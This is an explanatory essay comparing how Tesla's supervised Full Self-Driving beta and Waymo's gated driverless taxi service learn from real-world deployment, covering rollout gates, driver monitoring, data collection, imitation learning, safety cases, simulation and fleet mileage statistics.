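# Tesla's public beta and Waymo's gated rollout compared as ways of learning from deployment

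## The two rollouts, step by step

Tesla and Waymo are American companies that develop software to drive cars on public roads. Since October 2020, Tesla has offered owners of its cars a driver-assistance system for city streets as well as highways. It called the system FSD Beta until 2024 and now sells it as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised). Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet that began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs a taxi service in a limited set of cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Both companies use real traffic to find errors that they did not find on test tracks or in simulation, and both have used imperfect software around people who never agreed to take part. They differ in who is there to keep a software error from causing a crash, and in how they decide when to expand to more people, places or conditions.

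Understanding AI's *On self driving, Waymo is playing chess while Tesla plays checkers* describes a journalist's test of both services in San Francisco in March 2024. During 45 minutes behind the wheel of a Tesla Model X, the journalist had to correct the software twice, once to keep it from running over a plastic lane divider. Waymo's cars arrived with an empty driver's seat and drove for more than two hours without a mistake that the journalist noticed. One of those rides took 28 minutes on surface streets because Waymo did not yet allow its driverless taxis on freeways. A human driver would have taken the freeway and needed about 15 minutes. Both companies have since replaced that software, but Tesla customers, unlike Waymo passengers, still have to watch the road.

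Learning from deployment has five parts: the gate, the record, repair, measurement and harm. The gate is the condition that a company sets before it admits more people, places or conditions. The record is the data that the cars store and send back. Repair is the process of fixing a known fault and getting the corrected software onto the road, including the time this takes. Measurement is the attempt to use miles and crashes to show how safe the system is. Harm is what people suffer while the company learns. The gate comes first because it determines whose driving is recorded.

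### Levels, domains and miles

SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, in its standard J3016. At Level 2, the software steers, accelerates and brakes while a human watches the road at all times, ready to take over. At Level 4, the software does all the driving within stated limits, and if something fails, it has to bring the car to a safe state without relying on anyone inside. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, and Waymo's taxis are Level 4.

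The levels divide responsibility between the human and the system, though people often read them as a ranking of skill. Tesla emphasizes this in *Article 39*, the dashboard of safety evidence it published for European regulators, which quotes the standard's statement that a level "expresses the design intention for the feature". FSD could drive faultlessly for a year and remain at Level 2, because Tesla gives the human the task of watching for hazards and responding to them. To move FSD to Level 4, Tesla would have to relieve the customer of that task and the responsibility that goes with it, as well as improve the software.

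The label also matters legally, because many jurisdictions regulate tests of autonomous vehicles. The technology site Hackaday pointed out in October 2020 that Tesla could avoid those rules by declaring the driver responsible.

Engineers call the places, roads, speeds and weather in which a system may operate its operational design domain. Waymo's has boundaries that can be drawn on a map. On 3 November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026), the company added Torrance, El Segundo and Manhattan Beach to a service area of 210 square miles, which still excluded the city's main airport. Tesla's FSD has hardly any limits of this kind. On the product page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla tells owners that the car can drive itself "almost anywhere" under their supervision, on any type of road, and that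 they can turn the system on at any speed below 85 mph. The owner taps a button on the touchscreen to start it and presses the brake or turns the wheel to stop it. The owner also largely decides whether it is sensible to use FSD at a particular junction on a wet night.

An intervention, or disengagement, is a moment when the human takes over from the software. Supervised miles are those the software drives while a human is expected to correct it. Driverless miles, which Waymo calls rider-only miles, are those with no human driver in the vehicle.

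### Tesla's gates

In October 2020 Tesla sent the first version of its driving software for city streets to a small group of owners in its early access programme. Its older Autopilot software had steered only on highways, where traffic is more regular. Tesla told the testers to keep their hands on the wheel, but Hackaday noted that videos of people ignoring this appeared almost immediately. Tesla limited which owners could use the software but set no comparable limit on where they could drive.

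A year later, in September 2021, Tesla began letting owners who had paid for the option request the beta if they let the company score their driving, on a scale up to 100. The score estimated how likely a driver was to crash, based on five things the car measured: collision warnings, hard braking, hard cornering, following too closely, and times the older Autopilot had shut itself off because the driver ignored its warnings. Tesla admitted drivers with a perfect 100 first, in October 2021, and lowered the required score in steps during 2022.

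The score was a somewhat sensible filter, since a reckless driver is unlikely to supervise well. But four of its five factors described how a person drives by hand, whereas a supervisor sits with little to do and has to notice within a second or so that the car has begun a wrong turn. Only the fifth factor, Autopilot shut-offs, was relevant to supervising. The score also shaped the early record, because the first large group of testers were people who drove unusually gently, or who had learned to for as long as Tesla was scoring them.

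In November 2022 Tesla dropped the safety score requirement and made the software available to anyone in North America who had bought the option and asked for it. The only other check left was the monitoring inside the car.

Version 12 followed in early 2024. Earlier versions had combined neural networks with driving rules that engineers wrote by hand. Musk described version 12 as "end-to-end neural nets", meaning that learned networks handle the whole process from camera images to steering and braking. That spring Tesla also gave owners a free trial. Teslarati reported that Musk told investors the company had pushed the software to around 1.8 million vehicles and that about half of the people who had it were using it. Tesla added the word "Supervised" to the name with version 12.3.3 in March 2024, according to The Next Web's *Musk says the ‘acid test’ for Tesla’s self-driving is sleeping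 through your commute* (2026). Tesla changed the architecture and opened the software to its largest audience within the same few months. A company that waited for evidence before expanding access would probably have separated the two, to learn how the new design behaved before many more people relied on it.

The yearly mileage shows how the gates affected the amount of driving. The figures come from *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles*, a summary by the news aggregator Briefly.

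| Year | FSD miles in the year | Who could use the software |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 6 million | chosen owners; from October, drivers with top scores |
| 2022 | 80 million | drivers with lower scores; from November, every North American buyer who asked |
| 2023 | 670 million | every North American buyer |
| 2024 | 2.25 billion | buyers, monthly subscribers and people on free trials |
| 2025 | 4.25 billion | buyers and subscribers, in more countries |

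The biggest jumps, roughly thirteenfold and then eightfold, came as Tesla relaxed its driving-score requirement and then dropped it. The last figure is uncertain, because Tesla's European dashboard gives nearly 2 billion miles for 2025, less than half as many. The aggregator's series fits Tesla's running total much better, so the dashboard figure probably covers only part of the driving.

Tesla still releases each new version to this open population in waves. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports that version 15 went to a "first wave of customers" on 21 November 2026, with wide release planned for December. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* identifies these customers as early-access users. Phil Duan, who leads self-driving work at Tesla, said the gain over version 14 is hard to notice on any single drive and shows only over millions of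 miles. If he is right, no early tester can judge the new version from personal experience, and the wave is useful mainly because Tesla can combine results from many cars. A few weeks is a short time to do this, although a fleet of this size drives many miles in that time.

Tesla's release process is different in Europe. The software does not meet the UN regulation on driver control assistance, so Tesla has had to seek exemptions under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law and show that its system is at least as safe as the rules require. Among other things, it wants permission for the car to start manoeuvres by itself without asking for hands on the wheel, and to exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to keep pace with traffic.

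Tesla's evidence includes more than 793,000 miles driven by its own engineering fleet in eight European countries, with no collision that Tesla attributes to the software. Tesla also ran over 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six cities, each a single encounter with a roundabout, crosswalk, traffic light or similar feature. It reports a pass rate of 98.9 per cent across 6,974 roundabout tests, which implies about 77 failures, and no safety-critical event in any of the fixed-route tests. Tesla ran and graded these tests itself, but European authorities did require evidence about European roads before its customers could use the software there. Tesla did not set itself a similar condition for each American city.

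The Netherlands gave the first approval in April 2026. Five countries had approved the system by the start of September, according to Alvarez (2026) in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*, and a committee vote on EU-wide approval was due on 6 October. Later in September, Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* listed 17 markets, including ten European countries but still not France.

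Tesla has yet to offer customers unsupervised driving, the step Musk has promised for longest. He spoke of sleeping through a car journey as early as 2014. In April 2026 he said unsupervised driving would reach customers' own cars no earlier than the fourth quarter of that year, and conceded that the computer in roughly four million older Teslas cannot run it. Version 15 arrived in that quarter and still requires a driver to watch the road. Tesla has removed the human only in its own small robotaxi service, which it opened one area at a time, much as Waymo did.

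### How Tesla monitors the driver

Most of Tesla's gates concern the driver, so the rollout relies heavily on the system that checks whether the driver is paying attention. A cabin camera tracks the driver's face and gaze, and a sensor detects force on the steering wheel. If the driver's attention lapses, the car issues increasingly urgent warnings. If the driver remains inattentive, it issues an instruction to take over immediately, and if there is still no response, it slows down under control and stops.

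This sequence guards against someone who has fallen asleep or picked up a phone. It may not detect someone who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. Hackaday noted at the first release that people are poor at staying alert during a task that almost never needs them, and that Ford engineers had fallen asleep while testing the company's autonomous cars.

Tesla has figures that point the other way. On its European dashboard, it reports 67 per cent fewer fatigue events with FSD engaged than when people drive Teslas by hand. It also found that only 2.5 per cent of 513 million lane changes in North America came within seven seconds after an attention warning, though that is still about 13 million lane changes. Because this count relies on the monitoring system's own warnings, a lapse that the camera missed would count as attention. The fatigue comparison is limited because drivers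 choose when to switch FSD on, and Tesla cautions that its fleet comparisons are observational and do not control for traffic, weather or time of day. The figures make widespread inattention seem unlikely, but they do not show how quickly an apparently attentive driver would catch a sudden error.

Tesla can also make the check stricter or looser with a software update. According to release notes in Freedom Bunker's *Tesla Rolls Out “GTA-Style” Reality View For Full Self-Driving* (2026), a repost of other outlets' material, version 15 extends camera monitoring to more drivers who wear hats or sunglasses. The notes also list "reducing strictness in higher-speed driver profiles", the settings in which the car drives faster. That choice is hard to justify on safety grounds alone, since a driver has less time to correct a faster car. Tesla has also asked European regulators to let the car begin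 a manoeuvre while it is warning the driver to pay attention.

### Waymo's gates

Waymo also began with a human behind the wheel. In its early years, every test car carried a trained safety driver employed by the company. When the software made a mistake, the driver stepped in to prevent a crash, then documented what had happened so that engineers could work on the fault. Tesla customers who brake to correct their cars seldom leave a comparable account.

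Understanding AI explains that the method gets more expensive as the software improves. A safety driver may find several faults in a working day if the software errs every 50 miles, but the company may pay for weeks of driving to find one if it errs every 5,000 miles. Continuing until the software was shown to be safer than a human driver would have been prohibitively expensive, so Waymo had a financial reason as well as a technical one to remove the safety driver.

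Waymo admitted passengers in a fixed order, starting with its own employees and invited members of the public. Some early riders in driverless cars had to sign strict non-disclosure agreements. When Waymo opened a commercial service near Phoenix in December 2018, most rides still had a safety driver and the company picked the passengers. This was far less than Waymo had led people to expect earlier that year, when it announced deals for up to 82,000 vehicles. Software problems explain much of the delay. The reporter Amir Efrati wrote in August 2018 that Waymo's vans had trouble turning left across oncoming traffic, merging, and telling apart people who stood in groups.

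In October 2020 Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the general public in the Phoenix suburbs. The company had looked for the easiest setting it could find and chose wide residential streets in a dry climate. Joel Johnson, a student who had filmed dozens of his rides, recorded one that month in a crowded Costco car park. The car waited for the pedestrians to clear and then moved off without hesitating. Johnson said it would have braked violently in March 2020 and given up in July 2019. This is only one passenger's account, but it fits the idea that Waymo delayed public access until particular faults had become less of a problem.

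Waymo then expanded to denser cities. It began driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, first for employees and then for outsiders, and added paid service in 2023. It opened in Los Angeles in 2024, then in Austin and Atlanta. Freeways took longer because a driverless Waymo that can't tell how to proceed slows down, stops and requests guidance from a remote worker, and stopping is dangerous where traffic moves at 70 miles an hour. Waymo had tested on freeways with safety drivers for more than a decade before it began driverless freeway tests around Phoenix in January 2024. Public freeway rides started in late 2025, but the company later had to pause them.

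By November 2026 Waymo was serving 15 American cities, and it still adds territory by named district. It also gates access by age. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, citing TechCrunch, reports that accounts for 13- to 17-year-olds began in Phoenix in the summer of 2025 and expanded to Nashville the following year, then to six more cities. Some of the gates have little to do with evidence about the software. Service to the Los Angeles airport has waited on talks with airport officials and on an unfinished passenger train, and local politicians in San Diego have asked the state for more say over where and when the taxis may run.

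### The safety case and the readiness review

Local crash statistics cannot justify removing the driver in a new place, because no car has yet operated there without one. Waymo relies instead on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. On its public data page, Waymo calls its crash figures "retrospective validation" and bases its judgement of readiness on the methods that the safety case defines.

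Waymo has described those methods in technical papers since 2020. The top-level claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk in the domain under review, and the company has to support it at three layers. The hardware, including the sensors, computers, and backup braking and steering, has to work and fail safely. The driving behaviour has to be sound, both in ordinary traffic and when another road user does something dangerous. The operation around the car also has to function, including remote assistance, maintenance, and dealing with police and firefighters at an emergency scene.

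The evidence comes from hazard analysis, closed-course tests, simulation and miles with safety drivers. For near-crashes, Waymo simulates conflicts and compares the software's response with that of a model human who is never drunk, tired or distracted, a stricter standard than the average driver. Because the comparison is simulated, its value depends on how well the conflicts match those the cars will meet on the road.

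In the readiness review, Waymo's safety leadership checks a proposed release against a set of acceptance criteria. Each release covers one version of the software on one vehicle in one operating domain. Approval for the Phoenix suburbs therefore does not carry over to San Francisco, and a new vehicle or a move onto freeways requires another review. After launch, the company monitors whether the cars behave as it predicted in its safety argument.

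This gate is a more relevant test than a driving score because it evaluates the software in the setting where it will have to drive without human help. But Waymo both makes the case for each launch and judges it. It has published its framework but not the full cases, so outsiders mostly see the outcome in crash reports, after the decision. State permits add an outside check in California, but Waymo still makes the detailed judgement that a release is ready.

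### Scale, and what a mile counts

Tesla's programme is far larger than Waymo's. The company ended September 2026 with 1.74 million paying FSD customers, 67 per cent more than a year before. That number includes subscriptions and one-off purchases but not free trials, according to ClubAlfa's *Tesla consegna 486.532 auto nel terzo trimestre, ma l’utile crolla del 43%*. Tesla's public counter passed 10 billion FSD miles in May 2026 and stood at 18.0 billion on 25 November, about 7.17 billion of them in cities, according to Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग*. The latest billion took just over three weeks.

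Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. These five figures add up to the total, so it does not seem to include miles from newer cities such as Miami. At its recent pace, Tesla's FSD fleet covers the same distance in about six days.

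Waymo had around 4,000 cars in November 2026, according to InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There*, but they are spread very unevenly across cities. Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) cites a Bloomberg count from the start of September that put more than 1,200 in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens each in San Antonio and Denver. A new city thus starts with few cars, which limits the damage if the safety case has missed something. Waymo may find this restraint harder to maintain as it expands. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* relays a Semafor report, based on people familiar with the plans, that the company plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later.

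The ratio of the two mileages is about 66 to 1, but it means little because the two totals count different things. An FSD mile is one the software drove with a person there to take over. Tesla's cars report their mileage when the driver shifts into park, and the total includes trips on which the driver had to intervene. It also combines every version of the software, so a mile driven by the hesitant 2021 software counts as much as one driven by version 15.

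Owners also chose when to use FSD. Tesla reports on its safety pages that its American cars are driven manually for over 30 billion miles a year, compared with 9.48 billion FSD miles in North America over the latest twelve months. Owners therefore use FSD for at most about a quarter of their driving, and they can drive the difficult parts themselves.

Nobody in a Waymo car can correct the software during a trip. Remote staff may respond to requests for help from the software, though Waymo says they never drive the car directly. Waymo chooses the territory, and riders choose their trips within it. A Waymo mile is much closer to a test of the software alone than a mile in Tesla's beta, but only for the streets and conditions Waymo has already judged the software fit to handle.

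Even Tesla's own mileage figures may not all count the same kind of driving. Its robotaxi counter, which covers rides without a safety monitor in the car, passed 6 million miles on 24 November 2026. Eight days later Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous miles" for the same service. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether the larger number included supervised driving.

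## What the cars record and how it changes the software

To improve the software, engineers need to know what the car sensed and did when it made a mistake, and enough similar scenes to train it to behave differently. Mileage doesn't give them this information. Tesla collects these scenes from its customers' cars, including ones people are driving by hand, while Waymo now collects most of them from trips with nobody at the wheel.

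### How Tesla corrects an error

In 2022 Tesla's engineers described how they had corrected one mistake in the software. As a car approached a turn, the software mistook an empty parked vehicle for one stopped in traffic, which could make the car slow down for no reason. The engineers corrected the label on the video and added it to a test set of 126 clips of hard-to-judge parked cars at turns. They then collected thousands of similar scenes from customers' cars, corrected the labels in 13,900 clips and retrained the network on them without changing its design. The retrained network recognized that the vehicle was parked.

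The car can save and upload a clip when a driver takes over from the software or when a trigger fires. A trigger is a rule or a small neural network that runs in the car and detects something the engineers want to see, such as conflicting results from two cameras about the same object. The clip often contains 45 seconds to a minute of video, along with the car's speed and position.

Labelers then mark what the clip shows. Tesla employed more than 1,000 of them in 2021, but they could not keep up with the video its networks needed, so software on Tesla's servers took over much of the marking. Unlike the car, that software can use the whole clip. If a van disappears behind a truck and comes out on the other side, the software can work out where the van was in between. Tesla uses the result as the correct answer when it trains the car's network to make the same estimate from the earlier frames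 alone.

Most of the data the cars collect is not worth keeping. According to Teslarati, the fleet produces the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day. That is about 4.4 million hours, roughly what one would expect from all the Teslas on the road. People do most of that driving by hand. Tesla's vice president of AI, Ashok Elluswamy (2025), in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, told the computer vision conference ICCV that this is more data than the company could ever store. Tesla therefore tries to select a much smaller set that still covers the full range of driving. It needs a similarly balanced set for testing, since a random sample would consist mostly of dull motorway driving.

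Before Tesla releases a new network, engineers can replay old failures on it. Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, gives the example of a driver who intervened at night because the car had come too close to someone walking a dog. When engineers ran newer software on the same scene, it gave the pedestrian more room. To replay a scene, they use a second network that generates the view from all eight cameras in response to what the driving software does. They can also change the scene, for instance by making a car in the next lane cut across. The test's reliability depends on how realistic the generated scene is. If simulated pedestrians are more predictable than real ones, the new software may pass too easily.

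### Shadow mode and requests for rare scenes

Tesla can also test software in a customer's car without letting it control the car. In this shadow mode, a network makes predictions from the camera images, and Tesla compares them with what actually happened. According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019), the company used this method to train its cars to predict when another vehicle was about to move into their lane, and turned the feature on only after the predictions had become good enough.

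Tesla used shadow mode more heavily in 2021, when it was removing radar from its cars and had to estimate distance and speed from video alone. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) describes how engineers spent four months developing more than 200 triggers. Some flagged contradictions between the cameras and the radar, and others flagged difficult places such as tunnel entrances. The new network ran silently in customers' cars while Tesla compared it with the old network, the radar and the driver's behaviour. Tesla went through seven rounds of this. Dynamically Typed reported that the final dataset held a million ten-second videos with six billion labelled objects.

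Shadow mode works best for predictions that the rest of the video can confirm or refute, such as whether a car will cut in. It is much less useful for judging driving decisions. If the network would have pulled out but the human driver waited, the video can't show how the oncoming traffic would have reacted, and the human may have chosen badly.

When engineers already know what kind of data they need, they can have the fleet collect it. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes one case. Engineers saw that the boxes the software drew around partly hidden stop signs flickered, which showed that it had trouble with them. They trained a small model on the few examples they had and sent it to customers' cars to find similar images. The cars returned tens of thousands, enough to improve the main network. Tesla still collects data this way. The release notes in EV Inventory's *Tesla 2026.2 Release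 Notes* credit better handling of objects that hang or lean into the car's path to "sourcing infrequent events from the fleet".

None of this requires customers to use unfinished driving software. The rare scenes that Elluswamy showed at ICCV came from people driving by hand, and shadow mode works while a human is steering. Tesla could have collected much of this material by selling cars with cameras and a data connection. The public beta added a record of the software's own mistakes and of the moments when a human decided to stop it.

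### Learning from human drivers

In its European filing, Tesla describes FSD as a neural network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". This method is called imitation learning. During training, the network receives camera video, the route and the car's motion, and Tesla adjusts it until its steering and acceleration come close to what a good driver did in the same situation.

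Elluswamy's main argument for this method is that many driving decisions are hard to write down as rules. One of his examples is a giant puddle in the car's lane. With a clear view and nobody coming, most people would steer around it into the oncoming lane. A programmer would have to specify exactly how bad it is to drive through the puddle or enter the oncoming lane, and then do the same for countless other small choices. Human drivers show how they make these trade-offs every time they drive.

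But a network can copy the right action for the wrong reason. Thirty seconds of video from all the cameras comes to roughly two billion tokens, the small units of data that a network processes, while the output is only about two tokens, one for steering and one for acceleration. With that much input, some details will match the driver's actions by coincidence. In Elluswamy's example, a network might learn to brake when tree branches move, because branches happened to be moving in clips where drivers braked. Rare scenes help because they separate details that usually occur together.

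Elluswamy also concedes that a network can do very well when engineers compare its choices with recorded driving, and still drive badly. The usual explanation is that small errors accumulate. If the software drifts slightly towards the kerb, it reaches a position good drivers are seldom in, so it has seen few examples of how to recover and may drift further. This is the best technical case for recording interventions, because they come from positions the software got into by itself, which recordings of careful human driving rarely contain.

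Imitation also teaches the software habits that the law forbids. Tesla examined 708 European samples in which FSD exceeded the detected speed limit, and reports that in 98 per cent of the high-speed cases it drove no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it. Tesla offers this as evidence of sensible behaviour. A car that drives much slower than everyone else can be a hazard, but Tesla is comparing FSD with other drivers, many of whom speed.

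### Why interventions are hard to interpret

The log records that a driver took over from FSD, but it can't show what would have happened otherwise, because the driver changed the outcome. If the driver brakes as the car approaches a crosswalk, the software may have missed a pedestrian, or it may have seen the pedestrian and been about to brake a little later than the driver likes. If the driver takes over while the car is waiting to turn left, the software may have failed to notice a gap, or the driver may want to take a gap that is too small.

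Tesla has tried to resolve this by asking the driver. Since 2023, owners have been able to send voice comments after an intervention. Electrek reported that the company later required drivers to answer an on-screen question about the reason. Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design* (2026) lists the choices as Navigation, Preference, Discomfort and Critical. These categories sensibly separate a wrong turn from a fright, and both from a possible crash. But several owners told Electrek that the choices often did not fit and that they tapped one at random to clear the screen. The question also appears just after the driver has taken control, when the road may need all of their attention. Tesla has since moved it to a less obtrusive part of the display.

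Engineers can replay the scene in simulation without the human's correction and see whether the car would have hit anything. That removes some of the ambiguity, as long as the simulated traffic reacts realistically. It does not help with errors that nobody corrected. A driver who looks at the road without concentrating may let a bad lane change pass, and the log will look the same as if the driver had approved it.

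The number of miles between interventions therefore depends on the drivers as well as the software. With the same software, the number may fall if Tesla gives a free trial to thousands of nervous newcomers, or rise if experienced owners come to trust the system more.

### What Tesla's labelers described

For an investigation published in May 2026, Reuters interviewed nine former Tesla data labelers and a former self-driving engineer. The labelers had worked with hundreds of others in an office in Utah, where they marked examples of good and bad driving and reported problems to engineers. They said they regularly saw FSD fail to pull over for emergency vehicles or give motorcyclists enough space. Some clips showed cars failing to brake on motorway exits, and in one a Tesla hit a concrete wall. Five of the former employees said specific teams worked on FSD's trouble with school buses.

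Three people described a team in Palo Alto, known informally as the "trauma team", that reviewed near-misses of pedestrians. Its members needed special permission to view the footage, but some clips reached other teams by accident. Two people recalled videos in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD had not recognized someone in a crosswalk, and two others remembered Teslas nearly hitting children. Interventions in such cases are unambiguous, and Tesla evidently had enough of these cases to assign a team to study them.

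The account also describes how Tesla chose what to fix. Four former employees said managers often started projects after a news report or social media post showed FSD making a mistake. One project began with a video in which sunlight reflected off a passenger's watch, blinded a camera and shut the system down. Another, on railway crossings, followed news reports of Teslas failing to stop at them. Five employees said clips regularly showed speeding, which engineers and managers treated as a low priority.

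If the former employees are right, Tesla often gave priority to faults that had attracted publicity, which is odd for a company with triggers in more than a million cars. A more charitable reading is that Tesla already had these faults in its data and the publicity only moved them up the list. Either way, collecting scenes from a huge fleet did not settle which ones deserved attention. The faults that attract publicity need not be the most dangerous or the most common.

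Two large screens in the Utah office showed the miles between interventions. One former employee said the figure went "up and down like the stock market", with no consistent improvement, and staff saw some behaviours improve and others worsen with each update. Elluswamy calls this a "whack-a-mole problem" and argues that one large network, trained on all the data together, should avoid it. But the employees were describing the months before Tesla's robotaxi launch in June 2025, more than a year after version 12 had put a single network in charge of driving. If they remember accurately, the new design had not solved the problem by then.

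Reuters did not see the videos and relied on what the former employees remembered. Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions. The labelers saw only the clips assigned to them, and their job was to look at failures, so they could see that a mistake had happened but not how rare it was. Seven of them said they would not trust FSD to drive them, but someone who watches accidents all day may well feel that way about a fairly safe system. The screens are better evidence of how often mistakes happen because they summarized driving across the fleet, but the article gives no numbers from them, and the measure has the weaknesses described above. The investigation also disputes Tesla's published safety statistics, but its evidence about the learning process comes from these interviews.

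### How Waymo corrects an error

A Waymo has nobody in the driver's seat to intervene, so the company has to find mistakes in other ways. It has trained a system called the Critic to go through driving logs and flag poor behaviour, from breaking a traffic rule to braking uncomfortably. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company then generates a better way of handling the same scene, trains its driving software, called the Driver, on that example, and runs the retrained software in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the fault has gone. The update reaches the road only after the release review.

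Waymo also learns from requests for remote assistance, which mark scenes that the software could not resolve alone. In a Tesla, by contrast, the human notices the difficulty and intervenes. A Waymo car will not request help if its software misreads a scene with complete confidence, so the company also needs the Critic and complaints from riders and residents to find such mistakes.

Waymo has long depended on simulation. Waymo's *Where the next 10 million miles will take us* (2018) reported almost 7 billion simulated miles, about 700 times the 10 million that the company's cars had driven on public roads. The simplest kind of simulation replays a recording, but this goes wrong as soon as the new software drives differently from the recorded car. If a car once cut in front of a Waymo and the updated Waymo now brakes earlier, the recorded traffic doesn't react. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving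 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this to stepping into a video replay. The company therefore uses closed-loop simulation, in which other road users react to what its software does.

Engineers can change the weather, the time of day or the behaviour of other traffic in a real scene, and Waymo's simulator produces matching data for the cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Waymo can also use the simulator for reinforcement learning, in which the software tries different actions and receives rewards or penalties for the results. Waymo also stages conflicts on closed courses, where real sensors and brakes provide a check on the simulated ones.

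Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the Driver would risk "grading its own homework". But the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic all derive from the same model, the Waymo Foundation Model. If that model has never learned to recognize some hazard, the Driver could mishandle it, the Simulator could leave it out and the Critic could fail to flag it. Waymo trains each of the three for its own task, which should reduce this risk, but it has not shown how often they fail on the same hazard. Reports from people outside the company are useful partly because they do not depend on that model.

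### What each company can learn from its record

| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | about 500 years of driving a day, mostly by hand; Tesla keeps a small selection | millions of driverless miles a week |
| Rare scenes | wherever customers drive, if a trigger or a driver picks out the moment | within the service area, plus simulated variations |
| Sensors | cameras, with data on the car's motion and position | cameras, lidar and radar |
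| Outcome of the software's choice | unknown if the driver took over or the software ran in shadow mode | visible in the log |

Tesla's advantage is greatest for rare scenes. Its figures for manual and FSD driving imply that its North American cars together cover more than 100 million miles a day. They would meet an event that happens once in 10 million miles about ten times a day, while Waymo's cars might go weeks without meeting one. The difference is smaller in practice because Tesla has to recognize the event to keep the recording. If no trigger matches the scene and the driver deals with it calmly, the car may never upload the clip.

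Waymo has the better sensors. Its lidar measures the distance to an object directly, whereas Tesla has to estimate it from video and can get it wrong. But cameras are cheap enough for Tesla to put them in every car it sells. Kilian Weinberger, a computer vision researcher at Cornell University, described the choice in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* as a bet that a huge amount of video would be worth more than a smaller amount of lidar data from better-equipped cars.

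The last row of the table matters most for software that is supposed to drive alone. When a Waymo edges into a junction and another driver hesitates, the log shows how the hesitation ended. Waymo argues that only driverless miles reveal situations that humans "might unconsciously smooth over". The company has an interest in saying so, since it has more of those miles than anyone else. But a supervised car does provide little evidence about how the software recovers from a serious mistake, because a competent driver will intervene first. Waymo gets that evidence by letting the software keep driving with nobody in the car to prevent a crash.

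### The dispute over end-to-end systems

The two companies also disagree about what kind of software to train on these records. Tesla has relied on an end-to-end system since version 12. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads onboard software at Waymo, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that his company had tried purely end-to-end systems and found them "not able to meet our safety bar" at its scale. He argued that even the best models hallucinate and that a car cannot start over after a mistake.

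Waymo's objection is narrower than it sounds. The company says it also trains its foundation model end to end, so an error in the planned path can lead to adjustments in every part of the model, including the parts that interpret the sensors. But the model also produces a description of the scene, with objects and a road layout, that other software can use. A separate validation layer in the car checks each path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. This layer also uses AI and could make mistakes, but it only has to judge one proposed path at a time, which is easier than finding a good one.

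Elluswamy responds that dividing the system into parts limits how good it can become. If one part identifies objects and passes a list to another that plans the route, the planner loses whatever the list leaves out, such as how uncertain the first part was. He also points to Tesla's initial release in China, which the company says used no Chinese data. In one of the videos he showed, a car reverses along a narrow mountain road until an oncoming vehicle can pass. The videos are impressive, but Tesla selected them, and they do not show how often the same software needed help.

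Wayve, a British company that sells driving software to carmakers such as Nissan, has backed end-to-end learning since 2017. In *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, argues for combining this approach with world models, which are networks that generate realistic driving scenes. According to Sequoia's summary, world models "recombine and magnify" real data so that a car can handle situations it has never encountered. If this works well enough, a company could need far fewer real miles than either Tesla or Waymo has collected.

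Elluswamy denies that an end-to-end network is a black box. Engineers can have Tesla's network output the objects it has detected or an explanation of a decision in words, and trace a bad action back to a misunderstanding. This helps them correct a fault afterwards, but it can't block a bad decision while the car is moving, as a separate system could. Tesla's cars run copies of the network on two chips that check each other, but this mainly protects against hardware failure, since both copies would have learned the same mistake. In FSD (Supervised), the customer does much of the checking that Waymo assigns to its validation layer.

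Neither company has published a test of both designs trained on the same data. Waymo has not said what its safety bar was or how far the end-to-end systems fell short of it, and Axios pointed out that the standards it recommends favour a company with a long head start. Waymo's case is strongest for driverless cars, where a single confident error can cause a crash. Tesla's argument about what rules leave out is also persuasive, but it is compatible with an independent check on the network's decisions.

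## How long known faults took to fix

After engineers retrain the software to correct a fault, they still have to install the new version in the cars and check whether the fault is gone. Four dates show how long the whole process takes: the first public sign of the fault, the day the company or a regulator acknowledged it, the software change, and the first good evidence that the change worked. Outsiders can find these dates only for faults that became public. A mistake that Tesla or Waymo corrected within a week may leave no public record, so the public cases probably make both companies look slower than they usually are.

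Many of the dates come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls. NHTSA begins with a preliminary evaluation and moves to an engineering analysis if it finds signs of a defect. It then closes the case or presses for a recall. When the defect is in software, the recall is usually a remote update and a formal report, and the cars can stay in use. If NHTSA later doubts that the remedy worked, it can open a recall query.

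### Stopped school buses

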